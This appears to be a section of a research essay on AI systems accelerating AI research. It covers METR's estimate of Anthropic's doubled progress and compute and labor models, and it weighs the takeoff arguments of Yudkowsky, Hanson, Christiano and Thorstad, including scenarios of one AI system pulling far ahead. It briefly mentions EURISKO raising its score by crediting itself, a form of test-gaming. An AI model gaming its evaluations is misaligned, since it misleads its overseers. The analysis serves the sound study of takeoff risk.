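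Faster researchers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because they need computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's rough formula, the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labor here means what Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls serial labor acceleration, where a value of four means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. With compute unchanged, Kwa's labor speed-up of 2.8 would make research only 1.8 times as fast under this formula, and doubling the pace would take a labor speed-up of 3.5.

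### Working back from doubled progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated from METR's result how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates the contribution of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. A model's capability depends on the product of the two, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose capability on that scale used to rise by three units a year, two from algorithms and one from training compute. If it now rises by six and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute five, so they are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two had originally contributed equally, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. She puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3,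 but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She then assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labor must become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, it must become 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive.

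These figures apply at the start of the acceleration. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

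That adjustment could be much larger. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient every year, but have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past year. They are then about 5.2 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. If the returns parameter *r* is one, they are also 5.2 times as hard to improve by a given percentage, so research effort has to be 2.5 × 5.2 = 13 times what it would have been. With no additional computing power for experiments, labor would have to be 13², or about 170, times as productive.

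Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that. If *r* is two, the required labor speed-up falls to about 32 times after a year and 11 times after four months. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore consistent with fairly good returns and with AI having driven the acceleration for only a few months. That agrees with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. Anthropic may also have used more computing power for research, which would greatly reduce the required labor speed-up. If labor and experimental compute had grown by the same factor, each would need to reach 13 times its old level after a year, even if *r* is one.

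### More chips for research

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the speedup came from more computing power for testing ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used to test ideas. If AI lets a researcher prepare ten experiments in the time one used to take, a sensible company will get the chips to run them.

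In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the amount of labor per chip. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and chips cost the same as before, it pays to add chips until research has *K* times as many. The pace of research is then multiplied by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. To double the pace, AI only has to make researchers twice as productive, instead of the 3.5 times needed with a fixed number of chips.

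On a logarithmic scale, labor then accounts for 55 per cent of this speed-up and chips for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

The calculation assumes that every extra chip costs the same, which is doubtful when Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from customers. An AI-written summary, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), reports Tadepalli's answer that the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute before AI's share reached 80 per cent. It also quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who said they were limited by ideas and computing power, and no longer by code.

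Anthropic had more chips to work with. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady fourfold annual growth can't explain an acceleration. For more compute to explain it, research compute must have grown faster than before, and whether it did can't be determined from total spending.

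METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because their shares measure different things. If Anthropic added research chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then the gains from those chips were also due to AI. But if AI had doubled researchers' productivity while the number of chips stayed the same, research would have sped up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The effect with a fixed number of chips matters more for an explosion driven by software alone.

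Better data could settle much of the argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate computing power, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. During METR's visit, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

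### OpenAI's agents and training loss

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 23 per cent of research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The agents' average success rate obscures large differences between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If a project needs both kinds of work, people still have to step in for most of the complex inference coding.

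Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks can increase its success rate on longer projects by much more. Suppose a project consists of four such tasks, and the agent must complete all four without help. If its chances on each are independent, raising its success rate per task from 23 to 46 per cent raises the share of projects it finishes from 0.28 to 4.5 per cent, a sixteenfold increase. A gradual rise in ability could therefore look like a sudden threshold to someone who counts only finished projects.

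The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and researchers tend to give them harder ones as the agents improve. Success rates could then stay flat while the agents got better, or rise because researchers had learned which tasks to avoid giving them. Some of what looks like extra labor is also extra computing power, which can be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days.

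OpenAI itself doubts that its research has sped up as much as such numbers suggest. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced reaching its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as code written and experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

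Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of results. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any training for particular tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

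More computing power could hardly explain such a change. Under the scaling formula that Millidge used, every doubling of computing power lowers the loss by the same percentage. If OpenAI's loss had previously fallen at a rate that took one doubling per period, making it fall seven times as fast would take seven doublings per period, or 128 times as much computing power. Most of the change presumably came from better methods or better training text. The loss curve doesn't show whether AI or people found these improvements, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into better research.

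### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

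Anthropic approached this threshold quickly. In April 2026 it described its acceleration as well short of an AI-driven doubling. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

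At the start of November, Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. This is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, though it is close. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. With Tadepalli's 44 per cent, the figure is 1.4. But under the policy, AI need only be a plausible cause, and there is no rule for how much of the increase to attribute to it.

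A threshold based on the pace of progress can be reached before full automation, which is an advantage. METR had criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the risk from a large acceleration at that earlier stage. But this threshold doesn't measure whether progress is compounding. A laboratory that stayed at twice its old pace forever would be above it, while one that had gone from 1.1 to 1.3 times its old pace in a few months would be below it, even if its progress was about to accelerate sharply.

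### A faster rate, a compounding rate or a single jump

Suppose an index used to rise by 3 points a quarter, or 12 a year, and then rises by 24 in a year. Three different histories could produce that doubling of the annual gain.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Year | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant faster rate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Accelerating rate | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 24 | about 10 |
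| Single jump | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 3 |

The obvious candidate for a single jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic's staff began using in early 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit one step up at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores stay above the old trend. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

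The code figures fit a jump better. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview arrived, and 8 times in the second quarter. It therefore grew by a factor of 2.3 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 in the second. The last figure may cover only the first half of its quarter, but growth slowed even allowing for that. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, so this isn't strong evidence against METR's index.

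A new method can also raise the pace without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around 2024, when AI could do little research but companies had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Combining companies' data can even show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which could have happened without either company growing faster.

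A loop well below the compounding threshold can still double the pace of research for good, because it multiplies what people contribute. With *k* at 0.5, the pace rises to 1.5 times the old one, then 1.75, then 1.875, and levels off at two. AI would cause the whole acceleration, yet progress would fade away if people stopped contributing.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this kind of loop "lossy self-improvement". In his sceptical view, models become central to building the next models, but friction uses up part of each gain. Suppose a new model doubles the number of ideas a team can test, but a fifth of the benefit is lost to duplicated work, a fifth of what remains to waiting for chips, and a fifth of the rest to checking the agents' output. About half of the benefit is left. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, which is evidence against a sudden stop, but losses like these could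 together keep *k* below one even if there is no single bottleneck.

More capable models might also reduce the losses, which would raise *k*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for each stage of the loop. In the first stage, better models provide more research labor. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he previously believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labor. In the second, more labor produces more research. He argues that progress could not have doubled if computing power imposed a very tight limit, although a looser limit could still take effect later. In the third, more research produces better models. He thinks the returns here may be a little higher than he had believed, because new training methods made progress easier.

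Davidson concludes that the findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. Tadepalli's argument further weakens the evidence for continued acceleration. If Anthropic was adding research chips all along, it has not yet tested how far extra labor can go with a fixed number of them.

Davidson also argues that sceptics can't dismiss the result by doubting AI's role. If progress did speed up and AI contributed little, ordinary research must have yielded more than expected, which would make a future loop stronger too. But sceptics could instead attribute the speed-up to extra research compute, which can speed up progress without any change in the returns to research or in how much AI helps.

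## What the record means for arguments about takeoff speed

Both sides of the takeoff debate cite the same stalled programs, including EURISKO and self-compiling compilers. People who expect a fast takeoff think these programs never reached the threshold for recursive self-improvement, while sceptics see them as evidence that self-improvement slows and stops. Both readings need premises beyond the programs themselves, and the evidence bears on some of those premises much more than others.

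### Yudkowsky: the early programs lacked insight

EURISKO could change its own heuristics, but Yudkowsky points out that its changes were either blind or came from simple rules. A human engineer who knows why a design works never has to consider most of the alternatives. Yudkowsky calls this kind of knowledge insight, and his argument for a fast takeoff runs roughly like this:

1. The programs that have tried to improve themselves had little or no insight.
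2. Without insight, a program's gains shrink and stop, however much of its own code it can change.
3. A program with enough insight would make improvements that lead to still larger ones.
4. AI will go from too little insight to enough in a short time.

If all four are true, the early failures say little about what happens later, and takeoff is fast.

The old programs did lack insight. Massalin's superoptimizer had to test millions of programs because it couldn't tell which were promising. Programs without insight also mostly stop improving, but the learned optimizers that started with random weights were an exception. They had no insight either, yet for a while they got better at training themselves at an increasing rate, so gains can compound without insight, at least briefly.

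The premise about programs with enough insight is the important one, and language models are the first real test of it because they have far more insight than EURISKO had. About one in 35 of the changes Karpathy's agent tried was an improvement, whereas good programs in AutoML-Zero's search space can be as rare as one in a trillion. The searches counted success differently, but that can't explain a gap this large. Even so, the gains in such loops have tended to shrink.

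Yudkowsky could reply that the models in these experiments weren't improving themselves. This is fair, since Karpathy's agent was tuning a much smaller model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its scaffold but not its language model. He could also reply that the models still had too little insight. This could be true, but if a program counts as having enough insight only once it takes off, no failure could count against the argument.

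Testing the argument requires measuring insight separately from takeoff. One way is to ask a system to predict which of 100 proposed changes will help, and then test them all. Every system would need to start from the same program, because anyone's success rate falls as the easy improvements run out. On Yudkowsky's account, the gain ratio *k* should stay low as these scores rise and then climb steeply. He would probably be wrong if *k* rose only gradually, or if it levelled off below one in systems that predicted as well as the best human researchers. His upper limit for the threshold is many fast copies of an AI as able as John von Neumann. If a laboratory had such copies and its research ran ten times as fast but never got any faster, that would be strong evidence against him.

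The existing evidence doesn't favour the view that models go from too little insight to enough in one short step. GPT-3.5 usually damaged its own improver but sometimes improved it, and each new version of Claude Opus got somewhat further at writing compilers. These results concern the usefulness threshold, however, and the compounding threshold could behave differently.

In 2022 one of Yudkowsky's colleagues guessed that the two of them had earlier conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one that human ancestors crossed but chimpanzees did not. A huge, opaque neural network might cross one of those others first. AI capabilities could then jump without any self-improvement, and the history of self-improving programs would have little bearing on that jump.

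### Trends that self-improvement did not break

An AI researcher made the opposite argument in a 2010 essay. In the late 1980s he had added half a megabyte of memory to his home computer, and two decades later he added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but the benefit felt the same, because each had doubled what the machine could hold. He saw this "curve of capability" nearly everywhere, from chess programs to rockets to animal brains, and drew a conclusion about AI:

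1. In most fields, each doubling of the inputs brings about the same gain in capability.
2. If self-improvement could beat this pattern, growth would have broken its trend wherever people fed a technology's output back into its own design, as with programming tools, chip design and EURISKO.
3. Growth didn't break its trend in those cases. At best it stayed exponential.
4. AI that improves AI will therefore not beat the pattern either.

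The author also said what would prove him wrong, which was sustained faster-than-exponential improvement from any such loop.

Whether each doubling brings the same gain depends on the scale. One of his main examples is chess, which uses Elo ratings. In his paper for Forethought, Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. A program that gains 100 points a year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78 per cent a year. Neither number measures how useful a program would be for research.

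The expectation of a visible break is weaker still, because feedback can speed up progress without bending the trend. Suppose chip progress would have slowed by half every decade as the problems got harder, but better design software doubled the engineers' pace each decade. The two effects would cancel, leaving a straight line. Someone looking for a break would conclude that the feedback did nothing, even though progress in the second decade would have been half as fast without it. Engineers have used computers to design computers for so long that almost no recent period without the feedback is available for comparison.

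The claim that growth never broke its trend is now hard to defend, though it was reasonable in 2010. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast as before. Both changes came as AI began to do much of the work. But a faster pace does not establish sustained acceleration, so we can still make the narrower claim that no such self-improvement loop has yet outpaced exponential growth for long.

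Critics of the essay also brought up algorithms. People once expected that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take centuries, even if computers kept getting faster, but new algorithms made it possible far sooner. The author replied that any such task is a small part of a larger one, and that if it takes 5 per cent of the total time, even an infinite speed-up saves only 5 per cent. AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini fits this reply almost exactly, but Primer does not, because its two simple changes made the whole training run about four times faster.

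The essay admits one great exception, humanity. Over five or six million years, our ancestors went from a small niche to control of the planet, though their brains only tripled in size. The essay's explanation is that apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning but couldn't handle symbols, and gaining that ability made all the others far more useful. The essay argues that this couldn't happen with AI, because researchers were working on every promising ability at once.

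But today's AI is lopsided. OpenAI's agents, for instance, are good at checking training runs but still fail at most of the complex coding needed to run finished models. If a research project needs both abilities, the weaker one holds it back, and fixing that weakness could speed up the whole project at once. The essay's exception is therefore a reason to expect at least one more jump.

### Hanson: thousands of small insights

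Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. It has tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could improve each other and led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software in advance, because good tools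 also depend on "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the AI version of UberTool that Hanson disputes. A small team with one AI system and a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in software architecture, and the system quickly pulls ahead of everyone. Hanson's case against it has four steps:

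1. Most improvement comes from many small innovations and not from a few big ones.
2. A single team can't produce enough of them.
3. Competitors can copy most of what the leading team finds.
4. So no single system will pull far ahead of the rest.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson points to research finding that most innovation consists of many small advances, and says that no academic field advances in large jumps when progress is measured by citations. Self-improving programs mostly fit this pattern. Compilers and Karpathy's training program both improved through many small changes, although the training program's largest single gain came from better training text.

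The same evidence weakens the argument that one team can't produce enough small innovations, because AI agents are good at finding them. Karpathy's agent found 20 in two days, and a laboratory can run thousands of agents. If progress takes thousands of small insights, one company could in principle run its own large community of tool-building agents, which Engelbart could not. Still, Prime Intellect's agents needed new records from human competitors to keep improving, so for now even a large group of agents seems to depend on outside ideas.

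Others have quickly copied what developers publish. The open-source CodeEvolve soon rivalled AlphaEvolve, and Ullrich and Hack solved AlphaDev's sorting problem on a laptop. We can infer little from these cases about information that developers keep secret, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and outsiders cannot tell how long such information stays secret.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that few technologies advance in big lumps, few improve abilities broadly, and few powerful ones are kept secret for long by a single project. A technology with all three features would be rarer still. A reader replied that the first two probably go together in AI, because a system that could improve itself would advance quickly across many abilities. That would make the combination much more likely. If a tenth of technologies have each feature, one in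 1,000 has all three when the features are independent, but one in 100 does when the first two always occur together.

Hanson's conclusion is about who gets ahead, not how fast AI as a whole improves. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a very fast takeoff shared among many companies, and Hanson himself forecasts enormous economic growth.

### Christiano: somewhat good comes before very good

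The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on that. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the observation that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Applied to self-improvement, the argument is:

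1. Before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will build one that is somewhat good at it.
2. The weaker AI will already be useful for research, and people will use it.
3. AI will therefore overtake people as a source of progress when it is about as fast as they are.
4. So acceleration starts at the human pace and builds up from there.

The third step is less obvious. If AI could improve itself far faster than people could improve it, then an earlier and weaker version would already have overtaken them. Suppose AI's contribution to research grows tenfold every year. A year before that contribution matches the staff's, research runs at 1.1 times the pace of the staff alone. Six months later it runs at 1.3 times that pace, then at 2 times when AI matches the staff, and at 4.2 times six months after that. The change is rapid, but there are several months of warning.

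Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with faster takeoff scenarios. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas doubling at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years.

The programs in this history strongly support his starting point. In nearly every family of programs, somewhat good improvers came before better ones, and AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI while people still did much of the work.

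A somewhat good improver is less certain to be useful. Mix was almost useless on its own code until its designers began labelling programs in advance. Some improvers work but are not worth using, as has been true of supercompilers for decades. An agent that can do some single tasks may still finish hardly any long projects, so it might look useless until shortly before it became valuable.

Yudkowsky pressed this objection in a 2021 reply to Christiano, arguing that a design with 95 per cent of the right ingredients may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which share most of our biology but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. The history of program optimization fits his answer fairly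 well, since designers were aiming at better programs all along and sudden leaps like the one with Mix were uncommon.

Yudkowsky also objected that a small difference in *k* can make a huge difference to the outcome, and gave 0.999 and 1.001 as examples. This is true in the long run, but after 100 rounds the gains at 1.001 are only 22 per cent larger than those at 0.999, and they don't become a thousand times as large until about round 3,450. That many rounds can pass in seconds in a nuclear pile, but would take 66 years at one round a week. His example therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or *k* rises well above one soon after crossing it.

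His criticism of world output as a measure is stronger. He noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He expects output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass such obstacles. If he is right about the obstacles, research could accelerate gradually, as Christiano expects, without producing a four-year doubling of the economy.

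Christiano also predicted in 2022 that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was $1 trillion. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at one company, so people can begin to check this prediction. If AI is producing much less value than that in other fields, it would suggest that self-improvement can advance well ahead of AI's other uses, as Yudkowsky's scenarios require.

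### Thorstad: growth that has to last

The philosopher David Thorstad has a more ambitious target. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. The claim requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.
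2. Good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them.
3. Bottlenecks and physical limits slow most growth processes down.
4. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best steady gains in performance.
5. Nobody has offered evidence strong enough to outweigh these problems.

He concludes that we shouldn't place much confidence in such an explosion. As a warning about extending curves, he cites a model from 1960 in which the world's population becomes infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

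Almost every program family in this history supports the premise that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and a better angler doesn't change what is left. But better AI also adds more researchers, so diminishing returns alone don't settle how fast takeoff would be. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues only that the loop may fizzle out if each improvement takes more effort as the AI becomes more capable.

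Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns shows how much additional researchers matter. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold. He uses this to correct the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had derived an explosion from Moore's law by assuming constant effort. The correction is right, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over the same period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. But chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, and that bottleneck is a better objection than diminishing returns.

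Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips has risen 33-million-fold since 1972, yet few people would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement. This partly reflects the choice of scale, as Ord's point about Elo shows. A more basic reply is that a takeoff can begin without any rise in intelligence, since twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if each one is no smarter than before. But Thorstad is disputing a claim about intelligence, and he can answer that a million average researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would.

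In support of the premise about weak evidence, Thorstad criticizes Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person and suggested that a small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was. The STOP experiment illustrates the second point, because the model that started out better at the task was worse at making improvements.

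The objection to local evidence also applies to the sceptics. Compilers, superoptimizers and EURISKO cover only low levels of capability, so their shrinking gains are no better a guide to high levels than Turing's success is. The 2026 acceleration is no better a guide either, because it covers only about a year.

Thorstad makes a good case against confidence in an explosion that spans many orders of magnitude. His case is much weaker against something like Ord's example, in which AI research becomes ten times as fast and then gets no faster.

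### How good is the analogy?

All of this assumes that older programs for improving programs are some guide to AI research. They differ from it in several ways, some of which suggest a faster takeoff and others a slower one.

A compiler has an exact goal, the same output in less time, while "better AI" is much vaguer. The exact goal let the old programs test changes easily, so the fact that they stopped improving anyway counts against a fast takeoff. But an exact goal also limits how much there is to gain. Some version of a given program is the fastest possible, while nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI. Defenders of a fast takeoff can also reply that large parts of AI research do have exact goals, such as lower pretraining loss or cheaper training, and that a self-improvement loop could run on those parts alone. Such a loop would improve what laboratories can measure much faster than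 what they can't, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace does apply only to well-specified tasks.

Compilers also have to preserve the meaning of a program, while a researcher can replace one method with a completely different one. This difference is a strong reason to discount part of the evidence. The proof that a compiler gains nothing after one round depends on its output staying the same, and a superoptimizer would reject many useful changes to its own search as errors. But the sceptic can point to EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine and automated architecture search, which could all change what a program did and whose gains also shrank. Allowing changes in behavior also makes bad changes harder to catch, because a proof of equivalence can no longer rule them out and a program can raise its score by exploiting the test, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

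Older systems could not widen their own search space. People chose the instructions, layers or operations, and the search ran out of good candidates. An AI that can write any program does not have this limit, which favours those who expect faster progress. The best reply is that, in practice, an agent searches only a small part of the space open to it. Karpathy's agent could have written almost any training program, but in its first round it mostly adjusted settings. This reply is getting weaker, since GPT-6 Astra did more than adjust settings when it improved CompCert, though it used techniques that other compilers already had.

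Perhaps the biggest difference is in how a gain can be used. A compiler that runs 15 per cent faster finishes sooner, but the time saved is of no further use to it. An AI model that runs 15 per cent more cheaply lets a laboratory run about 15 per cent more AI researchers. The old programs therefore had a low gain ratio partly because speed was nearly useless to them, and that reason doesn't apply to AI research. Superoptimizers are the sceptic's best counterexample, because they could use all their extra speed to search further and still made almost no progress. How well the analogy holds then depends on whether finding better AI is more like searching for a 12-instruction program, where a nearly correct answer is worthless, or more like STOKE's easier problems, where each correct piece helps to find the next.

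A compiler can rebuild itself in minutes, so slow rounds of improvement can't explain why the older programs stopped improving. AI's rounds are slower, because training a leading model takes months and an enormous amount of computing power. The best counterargument is that small models and more efficient training allow many AI experiments to run with far less computing power. Such experiments are much more useful to a system that has new ideas to test, which a self-rebuilding compiler did not have.
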